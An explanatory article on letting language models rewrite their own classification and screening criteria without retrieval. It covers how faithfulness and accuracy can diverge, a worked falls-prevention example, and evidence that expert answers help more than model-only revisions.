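# Letting a language model rewrite its own task criteria without retrieval: what it can add, how it goes wrong and how to check it

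## What it means for a model to rewrite its own criteria

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. People often use them to sort and grade text. Research teams use them to select papers for literature reviews, political scientists use them to find protests and political violence in large sets of texts, and AI developers use them to grade other models' answers. Someone must first write the rules for the task, which are called its criteria. These can be a definition of a category, a screening rule, a marking scheme or a procedure.

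In self-augmentation, a model rewrites or extends its task criteria from its own knowledge, with no search, no database and no new input from a person. First drafts of criteria are often thin, and filling them in by hand can take months. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which two education experts defined 29 things that a tutor may do in a maths session. Every entry in their first version had an explanation, but the fields for examples and borderline cases were often sparse, and the experts met weekly for six months to fill them in. It is tempting to give this job to a model because it can write a page of definitions in seconds.

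### The step in the pipeline

Screening papers for a systematic review, a study that gathers all the research on one question, is a simple case. A person writes a sentence or two on which studies to include, and a program sends that text to a model to be made clearer or fuller. The program then pastes the longer text that comes back into a prompt (the text a model receives for one task) and sends the prompt once for every paper. The basic prompt in *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (2025) has slots for the criteria, the title and the abstract, and the model is to answer "include" or "exclude". Only the title and abstract change between papers, so a mistake in the criteria is repeated in every prompt.

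Models can screen large sets of papers quickly. Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues (2025) report in *AISysRev* that their screening tool typically handles 100 to 300 papers a minute, so ten thousand papers would take between half an hour and two hours. Earlier work cited in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) found that a person takes about 89 seconds per paper, which comes to nearly 250 hours for the same ten thousand. Few teams will reread that many decisions, but the criteria fit on a page and a person can read them in a few minutes.

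Longer criteria have different names in different kinds of work. A codebook defines the categories for labelling texts, with rules and examples. The tutoring codebook has five fields per label: its scope, clear examples, lookalikes that do not qualify, borderline cases that do, and cases outside the category. A rubric is a list of separate requirements for grading an answer. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) phrases each requirement as a yes-or-no check. A skill is a reusable file of instructions that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, reads before it starts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares a skill to an onboarding guide.

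### Where the added text comes from

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Knowledge in the weights, also called parametric knowledge, is what the model learned in training and can produce without looking anything up. With retrieval, a program fetches outside text and puts it in the prompt. *RubricRAG* (2026) tests retrieval for rubrics by giving the model similar examples to use as a guide before it writes. *Iterative Definition Refinement for Zero-Shot Classification via LLM-Based Semantic Prototype Optimization* (2026) gives the model a web page with its correct label and the score that the current definitions achieved. Those labels and scores come from outside the model, so this is not self-augmentation either.

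In *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a program fetches definitions and rules for each item from a store that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote beforehand, using only the category names and a task description. The paper calls this retrieval, but all of the text came from the model's weights. A study by He and colleagues is closer to the borderline with using outside information. Their writing model was given unlabelled remarks by tutors on which other models had disagreed, along with those models' reasons, but no expert guidance on how to settle the disagreements. They describe the result as the model's "best judgment".

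A line added through self-augmentation can't be checked against a retrieved document, as a line added after retrieval can. Writing down what it had already learned also gives the model no new information, though it can still change how the model applies the criteria.

### Who writes and who applies

The writing model produces the new criteria, and the applying model uses them on the items. One model can do both jobs. In a baseline from *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge model reads a user's request, writes four to seven checkable questions about what a good reply needs, and then uses them to compare two replies. *SkillsBench* (2026) has an agent write skill files for a fresh session of the same agent, which receives the files but none of the reasoning behind them. Anything left out of the text may therefore be lost, even when the same model writes and applies it.

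A stronger model can also write criteria for a weaker one, usually to save money. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write the definitions and two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Ministral-3-3B, apply them. Writing the definitions for a set of banking queries was a one-time cost of $3.40. Running the Qwen model then cost about 6 cents per thousand queries, compared with $4.11 per thousand for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used GPT-4 to rephrase questions for weaker models. It gave them the original question along with the new version so that they could still see what the person had asked.

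One model can also write the criteria for a different model of about equal strength to use. The risk is that the two models interpret the same words differently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a finding by Siro and colleagues that model-written rubrics are consistent within one model but diverge across models, and concludes that writing a single rubric for every model to use is unsound. A phrase that is clear to the first model may need to be spelled out for the second.

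### Four kinds of change

A rewritten set of criteria usually mixes four kinds of change, and they carry very different risks.

Rewording changes the phrasing but none of the decisions. Clarification resolves unclear wording in a way the original already supports. In an example from Deng and colleagues, GPT-4 was asked whether Mother Teresa was born in an "even month" and sometimes took this to mean a month with an even number of days. A rewrite that refers to the month's number, so that August counts as even, gives the question the meaning its author intended.

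An added domain fact is knowledge about the subject that helps the applying model recognise what the criteria already cover. *POaaS* (2026) describes a system for improving prompts to small models in which one component corrects typing errors, another paraphrases, and a separate one adds up to three facts. A new rule decides something that the original criteria left open or decided differently. When the tutoring experts had not settled a borderline case, the writing model had no information about which side they would choose, so any line it wrote about that case was a new rule.

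Clarifications and new rules are easy to confuse, because a short instruction implies more than it states. Zhang and colleagues count these implications as proper requirements, and most people would agree. For example, a walking tour for the elderly needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody asks for them. A limit of two kilometres would be a new rule, because nothing in the request supports two kilometres over three. A practical test is to look for an item that the original wording leaves undecided and whose decision depends on the added line. If there is one, the line is a new rule, however reasonable it looks.

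Some evidence suggests that rewrites go wrong more often when they add content. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite chatbot users' prompts. The models were told to keep the user's goal and to declare any added information and the assumptions behind it. Five of the researchers then checked 100 rewrites and judged that 74 kept the user's intent strongly, 21 kept it somewhat and 5 did worse. Most of the rewrites that kept the intent had only tidied the structure or shortened the text. Among software requests, the weaker rewrites tended to be those that made the prompt more specific. The sample is small, and many of the failures were a special case in which the model had toned down a request for explicit material.

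### The running example: exercise and falls

Suppose a team is reviewing research on whether exercise prevents falls. Its criteria consist of one sentence:

"Include studies published since 2000 of exercise programmes for older people that report falls."

A model asked to make this clearer returns seven clauses. The publication date has gone.

| Clause in the rewrite | Kind of change | A study that gets a different decision |
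|---|---|---|
| 1. The participants are aged 65 or over. | New rule | One with participants aged 60 to 64 |
| 2. The study is of an exercise programme. | Rewording | None |
| 3. Tai chi and balance training count as exercise. | Added domain fact | None, if the original is read correctly |
| 4. The study reports falls. | Rewording | None |
| 5. It gives falls as a rate or as a number of people who fell. | New rule | One that gives only the time to the first fall |
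| 6. The study is a randomised trial. | New rule | One that compares falls before and after a programme |
| 7. The participants live at home. | New rule | One set in a care home |
| (Missing: published since 2000) | New rule, by omission | One from 1995, which now gets in |

The age limit makes the vague phrase "older people" more precise, but the original sentence supports only an age limit of some kind, not 65 in particular. Specialists set the limit differently. *Evidence on physical activity and falls prevention for people aged 65+ years* (Sherrington, Fairhall and colleagues, 2020) admits participants from 60, despite its title. *Appraising the uptake and use of recommendations* (Copsey, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016) accepted a trial on any of three grounds: it excluded people under 60, its participants had a mean age of at least 60, or it described its target group as "older", "elderly"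 or "senior".

Clause 5 excludes some studies that do report falls, though it looks just as helpfully precise. The expert recommendations that Copsey and colleagues studied list several ways to report falls, including the total number of falls and the time to the first fall, and a study that gives only one of these fails the clause.

The requirements for randomised trials (studies that assign people to groups by chance) and for participants living at home are real rules in this field, and Sherrington and colleagues apply both. A model that has learned from many such reviews could easily add these rules as if they were part of the topic, but they belong to particular reviews, and the one-sentence version mentions only "studies" and "older people". Clause 7 could exclude relevant trials. Of the 34 fall-prevention trials that Copsey and colleagues examined, five took place in hospitals and three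 in assisted-living facilities.

Clause 3 is factually correct, since Sherrington and colleagues treat both tai chi and balance training as types of exercise. It doesn't change the criterion's boundary as long as the model applying it doesn't treat the two as a complete list. Their review also covers dance, walking and resistance training.

The missing date condition is the easiest change to overlook because there is no new line to object to. There may be a good reason to leave it out. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä point out that models can struggle to judge when a paper appeared from its title and abstract alone, so a team might prefer to filter by date with an ordinary database query. But someone would have to decide that and set up the filter, and here the condition has dropped out without either step.

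The rewrite contains no clarifications in the strict sense. "Published in 2000 or later" would have been one, as would a line explaining that the study must report falls in its results, not just mention them in its introduction.

### Faithful and accurate

A faithful rewrite keeps every condition of the original and adds no new rule without approval. An accurate rewrite leads the model applying it to decisions that match a reference standard, usually a set of expert labels. A rewrite often has both properties, but it can have one without the other.

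Suppose the falls team has already screened 500 papers by hand and, out of habit, excluded everything except randomised trials. This habit shows in the team's labels but isn't stated in its sentence. Clause 6 will then raise the rewrite's measured accuracy. If the team had instead kept studies of every design, the same clause would lower accuracy. The clause is equally unfaithful in both cases, because nobody asked for it.

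Accuracy can also stay almost the same while individual labels change. When GPT-5.6 Sol revised the whole tutoring codebook without expert validation, accuracy went from 0.534 to 0.531, but these figures don't show how many remarks received a different label. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) counted such changes during automatic prompt revision and found that up to 17 outcomes had changed when the net change was a single item. Nine corrected answers and eight newly wrong ones, for example, would produce that result.

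The split is easier to see in image generation. *Sem-DPO* (2025) deals with models that learn to rewrite prompts so that people will prefer the resulting pictures. Some rewrites produced more attractive pictures of something the user had not asked for. *Sem-DPO* therefore penalizes drift, the change in meaning between the original and the rewrite. Similarly, *POaaS* accepts an edit only if the new wording stays within a set distance of the old. Both treat fidelity as a separate requirement because a good score does not guarantee it.

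A new rule may still be a good one. The team may read clause 6, realise that it wanted randomised trials all along, and adopt the clause, since review guidelines allow researchers to refine their criteria during the search. By approving the clause, the team makes it its own decision. If the clause is used without approval, readers of the finished review would wrongly believe that the one-sentence rule had selected the studies. When a project has no labels yet, which He and colleagues describe as a common starting point, the team can't measure accuracy but can still compare the rewrite with the original.

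## What a model can supply from its own weights

Before asking a model to fill a gap in the criteria, someone should decide whether the model could have learned the missing information in training. In the falls review, for example, published research answers whether tai chi counts as exercise, and any large model has trained on plenty of that research. But only the team can say whether it wants studies set in care homes, so a model's answer to that question would be a guess, even though it would look like the answer about tai chi.

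### The argument that a rewrite adds nothing

A short argument suggests that self-augmentation can't add any information at all. Call the written criteria C, the model's weights W, the rewrite R and the requester's actual intention Y. The model produces R from C and W, perhaps with some random variation in the wording, and from nothing else. Anyone who already has C and W therefore learns nothing further about Y by reading R. In the notation of information theory:

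I(Y; R | C, W) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the bar means "given".

This result is related to the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the theorem to messages that one model call passes to the next, and their proof carries over to criteria. Suppose someone has a good method for guessing the requester's intention from the rewrite. A second person who has only the criteria and the weights can generate a rewrite in the same way, apply the same method to it and be right just as often. So the rewrite cannot reduce the lowest achievable error rate.

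The weights are essential to this statement. A volunteer who has never read about falls could learn a good deal from the line about tai chi, because the volunteer has C but not W. An applying model that shares the writing model's weights already has both C and W.

The theorem also points to a risk in discarding the original criteria, because a rewrite can carry less information than they did. In the falls example, the rewrite dropped the date condition. If the prompt includes the original beside the rewrite, as Deng and colleagues did with their rephrased questions, the model applying the criteria can still find the lost condition.

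### What changes when a fact is written out

The proof assumes a reader who uses all available information perfectly. Tran and Kiela point out that their guarantee no longer holds when a model uses its input poorly, and real models often do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between a perfect reader and a limited one with an encrypted message. The encrypted text holds the same information as the plain text, so decrypting it adds none, but a reader who can't break the code can use only the plain text.

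Their theory measures information relative to V, the set of prediction methods that a particular reader can carry out:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the smallest average error that any method in V can reach when predicting Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the smallest after seeing X. If V contains every possible method, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. With a narrower V, processing X can raise the result. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that the processing makes existing information more usable without creating any new information.

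That wording suits criteria better, because computation can only work out what its inputs already determine. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of a game and no human data. The rules determine which positions are won, so enough computation can find good moves. But if a team writes "older people", no amount of computation can establish whether they meant to include a 62-year-old, because the words don't settle it.

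Writing out facts that the model does hold can have a very large effect. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained language models on invented biographies of 100,000 people, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The models could state almost every person's birth date and 98% of their university subjects. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models to answer simple questions that depended on those facts, and tested them on people who weren't covered by the training questions.

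| Question | Guessing | Answering directly | Writing the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? (10,000 people in training) | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Which of two people's subjects ranks higher on an arbitrary list? (50,000 people in training) | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

In the second task, the models had the subjects in their weights but could barely use them without first writing them down. Practice with written-out facts didn't remove this need, as those models scored 55.0% when they had to answer directly. GPT-4 had the same weakness in 2023. It could give the birth dates of the celebrities in the test 99% of the time, but it compared the dates of people born between 1900 and 1950 correctly only 71.1% of the time.

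Allen-Zhu and Li note that facts already in the prompt don't cause this difficulty. GPT-4 could tell whether two given numbers had an even sum without first writing the sum. This is the best case for self-augmentation, because criteria are in the prompt for every item, so a fact that the writing model recalls once is available whenever the applying model needs it. For example, an abstract might mention the Otago programme without explaining that it consists of strength and balance exercises. If the criteria explain this, the applying model doesn't have to make the connection itself.

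### How much newer models need this

Recent models store far more facts but still have trouble recalling them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the passage preceding it, and as known if the model could correctly answer four questions about it that varied in wording and direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them when answering without reasoning first. Rare facts were almost as likely to be stored as popular ones but much less likely to be recalled.

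Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. A reasoning model can therefore supply for itself, on each item, much of the help that a written-out fact would give. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, saw this when they told models to recall a medical code's surrounding chapter and neighbouring codes before saying what it meant. For the version of Kimi-K2.5 without reasoning, the share of questions it got wrong in all three runs fell from 29% to 6%. The reasoning version stayed at 4% because it already recalled the hierarchy unprompted.

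Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models do not reason their best by default when the task is to recall a fact. Still, added domain facts should help most when the model applying the criteria is small or runs with reasoning switched off, as it often will when a team needs to screen thousands of papers cheaply.

Instructions to look for ambiguity have had less consistent effects. In one condition, Tran and Kiela asked models to identify the ambiguities in a question, propose interpretations and choose one before answering. This mainly helped the Gemini models and did not reliably help the open-weight ones.

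A gain after a rewrite may also have little to do with the new text's content. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy on a set of factual questions was still 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. They then took the related facts from the model's real reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning off. These facts helped considerably more than filler of similar length. For instance, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list of the first nine. So content matters, but a comparison between long and short criteria should allow for some effect of length alone.

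The same study shows the risk of relying on recalled facts. When all the related facts in the model's reasoning were correct, 41.4% of its final answers were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was false. On a second set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions make both false facts and wrong answers more likely, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a gap when they compared answers to the same question.

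### Early methods and a second model

Researchers have been having models write their own background material for a few years. In generated knowledge prompting, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model writes relevant statements about a commonsense question and then uses them to answer it. In recitation, from Sun and colleagues, the model reproduces a passage from memory before it answers. Yu and colleagues proposed to "generate rather than retrieve", replacing the passage found by a search with one written by a model. All three methods helped models answer questions. Yu and colleagues also found that when a generated passage and a retrieved passage both contained the answer, the reading model was more likely to find it in the generated one.

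Lee, Oh and Thorne (2023), in *Knowledge Corpus Error in Question Answering*, tried to explain this. They took passages that people had already marked as supporting the right answer, had GPT-3.5 or Claude reword them, and gave a reading model either the original or the reworded version. Rewording usually raised accuracy on three of four question sets. It cut irrelevant detail, joined facts that were separate in the source and added some common sense. On the fourth set, accuracy fell (for GPT-3.5, from 95.7% to between 91% and 93%). The supporting facts there were already short and clean, and the rewording picked up distracting material from the wrong answer options.

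These results support only a modest claim about criteria, because the rewording model could see the question. It could therefore select exactly what the reader would need, and it sometimes came close to answering. When the question was whether Bruce Lee had missed a graduation ceremony, Claude concluded in its reworded passage that he "probably did not attend". A model that rewrites screening criteria hasn't seen the papers, so it can't tailor its text to them.

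Lee and colleagues also had each model read the other's rewording. On one set of multi-step reasoning questions, GPT-3.5 scored 54.6% with the original passages, 56.4% with its own rewording and 70.5% with Claude's. This is consistent with the no-information argument, which is only about what a rewrite adds to the weights that produced it. A different applying model has different weights, W′, so I(Y; R | C, W′) can be greater than zero.

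In that case the writing model can supply facts that the applying model never stored and facts that it stored but can't recall. Calderon and colleagues found that storage improves with scale, so the first kind matters for small models. The small models in Wu and colleagues' study could benefit from both kinds. A stronger writing model does not supply the requester's unstated choices, because neither model contains them.

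### Public facts that the model doesn't hold

Public facts can be missing from a model's weights. The clearest evidence comes from *DRIFT* (Zhang, Borchert and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that translates theorems from ordinary language into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A correct translation has to use the exact definitions in a particular library. The system breaks the theorem into concepts, looks up a definition for each, and adds up to three theorems that show the definitions in use.

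In one test, they removed all retrieved text and gave the translating model only the list of concepts, each with a guess from the weights at how to write it in Lean. They compared this with the full system and with a version that had neither the list nor any retrieved text. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that were provably equivalent to the reference translation.

| Model and source of help | ProofNet | MiniF2F | ConNF |
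|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, full system | 17.38 | 24.55 | 54.84 |
| GPT-4.1, own recall | 13.64 | 20.09 | 3.64 |
| GPT-4.1, no help | 9.36 | 23.21 | 4.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, full system | 18.18 | 22.77 | 46.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, own recall | 19.79 | 24.55 | 5.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no help | 15.51 | 22.77 | 8.12 |

ProofNet contains undergraduate theorems that use Lean's main library, and MiniF2F contains competition problems that need few library definitions. On these two benchmarks, replacing retrieval with recall lowered GPT-4.1's score by about four points and raised DeepSeek-V3.1's by nearly two. Writing out its knowledge seems to have helped DeepSeek-V3.1 use it, much as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

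ConNF comes from a research-level proof in set theory with its own library of 1,348 formal objects. On ConNF, switching to recall lowered GPT-4.1's score by 51 points and DeepSeek-V3.1's by 41, and both models did slightly worse with their own recall than with no help. Recall raised the share of GPT-4.1's translations that passed Lean's basic check for valid statements from 7.28% to 10.41%, but fewer translations had the right meaning.

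Missing definitions account for only part of the 51 points, because the test also removed the example theorems. With retrieved definitions and no examples, GPT-4.1 scored 35.90%, still 32 points above its score when it relied on recalled definitions. The library is public, and a newer model may have learned it. But any team whose criteria depend on a recent guideline or a specialised coding scheme could still get fluent definitions of terms the model has hardly seen.

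Comparing two answers from the same model takes little computation and can help find such gaps. *PAIRS* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model answers each question once directly and once after writing its own background passage. If the answers agree, the system accepts them; otherwise it searches. Across six sets of questions, it searched about 75% of the time and answered 35.0% exactly right, compared with 33.7% for ordinary retrieval on every question. A version that used the same search method every time reached 35.6%, which suggests that some of the agreed answers were wrong. Someone preparing criteria could use this check to decide which facts to look up first, but should still verify any fact that would change many decisions.

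### Private conventions

The double-answer check doesn't work for the team's own choices. A model might say "65 or over" both times because that is a common limit, even if this team uses a different one. If two competent teams could write the same sentence and disagree about the missing piece, that piece is a private convention, and a model can only guess it from what is usual.

Models guess many unstated requirements. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and left half of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather. Exclusion rules and rules for borderline cases are mostly conditional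 too. The researchers chose requirements that many developers would share, so one team's peculiar habits should be harder to guess than the requirements tested here.

The guesses were also unstable. Results for a requirement varied more than twice as much between prompts when it was unstated as when it was stated. After an update from one version of GPT-4o to the next, the model was 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. Writing a guess into the criteria should make the model follow it more consistently, even if the guess is wrong.

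Suppose 100 teams use the same sentence about "older people", with 80 meaning 65 or over and 20 meaning 60 or over. Each team has 40 studies whose participants are all aged 60 to 64. Suppose also that, if the criteria give no age, the applying model guesses the cutoff separately for each study and picks 65 in 80% of cases.

| Criteria | Correct decisions for a team that means 65 | Correct decisions for a team that means 60 | Average over all 100 teams |
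|---|---|---|---|
| "Older people" | 32 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 68% |
| "65 or over", added by the model | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 80% |
| The age that the team gives when asked | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 100% |

Adding the age limit improves the average by 12 points, so a developer who tests the rewriting step on many teams will probably want to keep it. For one team in five, though, it replaces scattered errors with a rule that is wrong every time. Checking the model's consistency would not warn that team, because two runs over the same 40 studies would agree on about 68% of them before the change and on all of them afterwards.

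A real model wouldn't choose at random like this. It would probably apply much the same limit to most studies even without the added line, so the line would change fewer decisions. Either way, the rewrite doesn't change the uncertainty about what a given team meant. With odds of 80 to 20, that uncertainty is 0.72 bits, and one answer from the team reduces it to zero.

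## Measured effects on classification and screening

If a model can only guess at a team's private conventions, its rewrite should help little where those conventions decide the hard cases. A few answers from the team should help much more. He et al. tested something close to this with their tutoring codebook. GPT-5.6 Sol revised the experts' first version in several ways, once with no expert input and otherwise with up to three hours of each expert's time.

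### A codebook revised with and without experts

The task was to give each tutor remark one of 30 labels, either one of the 29 tutoring moves or "None". Six models from different companies, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied each version of the codebook to 4,032 remarks that the two experts had labelled. Only the codebook changed between runs. The researchers combined the six models' answers into one label per remark in eight ways, such as by majority vote, and averaged the eight scores.

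In the model-only revision, GPT-5.6 Sol revised the codebook one label at a time. For each label, it received the experts' entry and up to 30 unlabelled remarks on which the six models had disagreed about that label, with each model's choice and reasons. The remarks came from separate sessions. Including them makes this a borderline case of self-augmentation, because the disagreements point to unclear parts of the codebook.

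The researchers tried three ways of bringing the experts in:

- **Editing.** The experts went through the model's draft entries for 12 labels and accepted, rejected or changed each field. This took them 53 minutes each on average.
- **Answering questions.** GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six questions about each of 12 other labels, and the experts answered them without seeing the disputed remarks. This took three hours each.
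- **Labelling with reasons.** The experts labelled 120 disputed remarks between them and explained each choice, in slightly less than three hours each.

GPT-5.6 Sol then turned the answers, or the labels and reasons, into new codebook entries. The table below reports accuracy and weighted F1. F1 combines precision (of the remarks given a label, the share that should have it) with recall (of the remarks that should have a label, the share that got it). Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for all labels, counting common labels more heavily.

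| Version of the codebook | Entries open to revision | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 | 53.4% | 0.536 |
| Revised by the model alone | 30 | 53.1% | 0.547 |
| 12 model entries edited by experts, the rest left as they were | 12 | 52.0% | 0.521 |
| 12 model entries edited by experts, the rest revised by the model | 30 | 53.7% | 0.557 |
| Expert answers and disputed remarks | 12 | 55.2% | 0.565 |
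| Expert answers only | 12 | 56.2% | 0.567 |
| Expert answers and the model's summary of ambiguities | 12 | 58.0% | 0.586 |
| The same, extended to other labels that the answers concerned | 25 | 60.5% | 0.613 |
| Expert labels with reasons | 24 | 64.9% | 0.658 |
| Revised by the experts over six months | 30 | 57.8% | 0.583 |

Using the model's own revision, the applying models classified about 12 fewer of the 4,032 remarks correctly, while weighted F1 rose by 0.011. Rewriting all 30 entries made practically no difference to the overall score.

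Adding expert answers to the model's summary of ambiguities raised accuracy to 58.0%, even though this version changed only 12 entries. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the summary from the same kind of disputed remarks it saw when working alone. It could evidently find unclear points in the codebook without help, but it needed the experts to settle them.

Editing helped far less than answering questions, and one of the two edited versions scored below the initial codebook. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts spent less than a third as long on editing and worked on different labels. Still, someone reading a plausible draft mostly reacts to what is in it, but has to make a decision when asked about a borderline case. The two experts gave the questions the maximum rating of 7 both for mental effort and for raising distinctions they hadn't considered, and gave editing a 5 on both.

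A fault in the instructions may have lowered the model-only revision's score. In this codebook, "near-hits" are lookalikes that don't qualify for a label, and "near-misses" are borderline cases that do. The prompt seems to have reversed these definitions, since it called for near-hits to which most of the models had given the label and near-misses that fail one of its conditions. The version built from expert answers and disputed remarks used the same wording, and it was the weakest of the four versions based on questions. With a corrected prompt, the model alone might have scored somewhat above 53.1%.

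### Hard labels and easy ones

He and colleagues also ranked the labels by how much the six models disagreed when using them, and split the labels into three groups of ten. The table shows weighted F1 for each group.

| Disagreement | Remarks | Initial | Model alone | Best version with questions | Labels with reasons | Six months of expert revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,141 | 0.295 | 0.323 | 0.526 | 0.568 | 0.429 |
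| Medium | 740 | 0.546 | 0.519 | 0.570 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Low | 2,151 | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.727 | 0.667 |

The model's revision raised the score slightly on the hardest labels and lowered it by about as much on the middle group. Expert labels with reasons nearly doubled the score on the hardest labels. These include "revoicing" and "restating", whose names do little to distinguish them. The low-disagreement group includes "feedback correct", which most people could apply from the name alone.

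An earlier experiment in the same project suggests that models have difficulty predicting the experts' decisions. The two experts had initially disagreed on 336 remarks and later settled on a label for each. The researchers gave each of two GPT-4o agents one expert's original label and had them debate for up to ten rounds. The agents reached the experts' eventual decision in 52.1% of cases. Giving each agent a persona based on its expert's doctoral thesis lowered this to 47.6%. If the experts usually settled on one of their two original labels, picking between them at random would have done about as well. GPT-4o is an old model, but a newer one would also lack access to what the experts said to each other.

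Automatic prompt optimisers didn't solve the problem either. These programs repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keep the changes that seem to improve the results, which they usually need correct labels to judge. He and colleagues adapted two of them to work without expert labels, using labels on which the models agreed instead. On a separate set of 586 remarks, the initial codebook scored 55.0%, the two optimised codebooks scored 48.7% and 51.2%, and a revision based on model disagreements scored 51.5%. The difference between the initial codebook and the disagreement-based revision is only about 20 remarks, but all three revisions made without expert labels scored below the initial codebook.

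These results come from one project with two experts, and each model labelled the remarks only once per codebook. Before the experts answered any questions, they had finished their six months of work and labelled the test remarks themselves, so they had already settled many of the issues they were asked about. A team at the start of a project shouldn't expect three hours of answers to replace that experience, which each expert put at roughly 300 hours. The experts also left agreed labels unchanged as the codebook developed, so some early labels may not match the final rules, which would lower the final codebook's score. None of this affects the comparison between the initial codebook and the model's own revision, since the experts contributed nothing new to either.

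### Screening rules that people refined

Huotala and colleagues measured how refining the criteria affects paper screening, but people did the refining. One author reworded the criteria and another checked the changes. They expanded abbreviations, split criteria that contained several conditions, turned negative statements into positive ones and removed criteria that a model couldn't check from a title and abstract. When a term was vague, they looked for its definition in the original review. A model working without retrieval can't do that, so the study is better evidence of what careful human editing achieves than of what a model could achieve by rewriting its own criteria.

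One study chose seven software-engineering reviews on which models had done badly and tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 448 papers. Average F1 rose from 0.16 to 0.19. Recall, the share of relevant papers the models kept, rose from 12% to 17%, so the models still discarded about five relevant papers in six. Almost half of the gain in recall came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose recall rose from 11% to 31%.

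The results are less favourable on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for correct and incorrect decisions among both inclusions and exclusions, with 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. It fell from 0.12 to 0.11 on average, and from 0.14 to 0.08 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The margins of error are wide, but the pattern suggests that the models became more likely to include papers without getting better at recognising the relevant ones.

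Removing rules could produce this pattern on its own. The models judged each rule separately, and a program combined their judgements using a formula that typically excluded a paper if it failed one inclusion rule. If a rule requires publication after a certain year and the abstract gives no date, a model may answer "no", which would usually exclude the paper. In one review, the refinement removed four inclusion rules and one exclusion rule about such details. Any gain in recall from these removals isn't due to clearer wording.

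The effects on individual rules were uneven. Huotala and colleagues measured how far the models agreed with each other on each rule, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. In a review about minimum viable products (early, basic versions of a product), they carefully turned two inclusion rules into exclusion rules, trying to preserve the original wording. Agreement rose from about 0.14 to 0.75 on one rule and fell from 0.74 to 0.13 on the other.

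Another review had a single rule that excluded articles that merely described the use of prototypes, weren't in English, weren't peer reviewed or were duplicates. After the researchers split the rule, the models agreed perfectly on whether an article was in English. On the part about prototypes, agreement was 0.42, compared with 0.48 for the original combined rule. Splitting the rule usefully isolated the difficult judgement but didn't make it any easier, though Huotala and colleagues count this case as clear evidence for splitting rules.

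Changing the model that applied the criteria had little effect either. On a sample from all 24 reviews in Huotala and colleagues' benchmark, the average correlation coefficient was 0.347 for seven older models and 0.365 for the eight newer ones. Differences between reviews were much larger. The same paper describes an experiment by Józwiak and colleagues in which experts labelled the 100 papers on which models disagreed most. Prompt optimisation then raised recall for every model, by between 3.7% and 37.1%. As in the tutoring project, the larger improvements came in a study where experts had ruled on disputed cases.

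### Definitions for categories that had only names

Wu and colleagues report the clearest gains from model-written text, in tests where small models used guidance from GPT-5.6 Sol. Using only the category names and task description, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a definition of each category, a list of keywords, and "boundary rules" for telling similar categories apart, each in a separate step. For instance, a boundary rule for sorting scientific papers might assign work centred on algorithms and software to computer science, and work centred on circuits and devices to electrical engineering.

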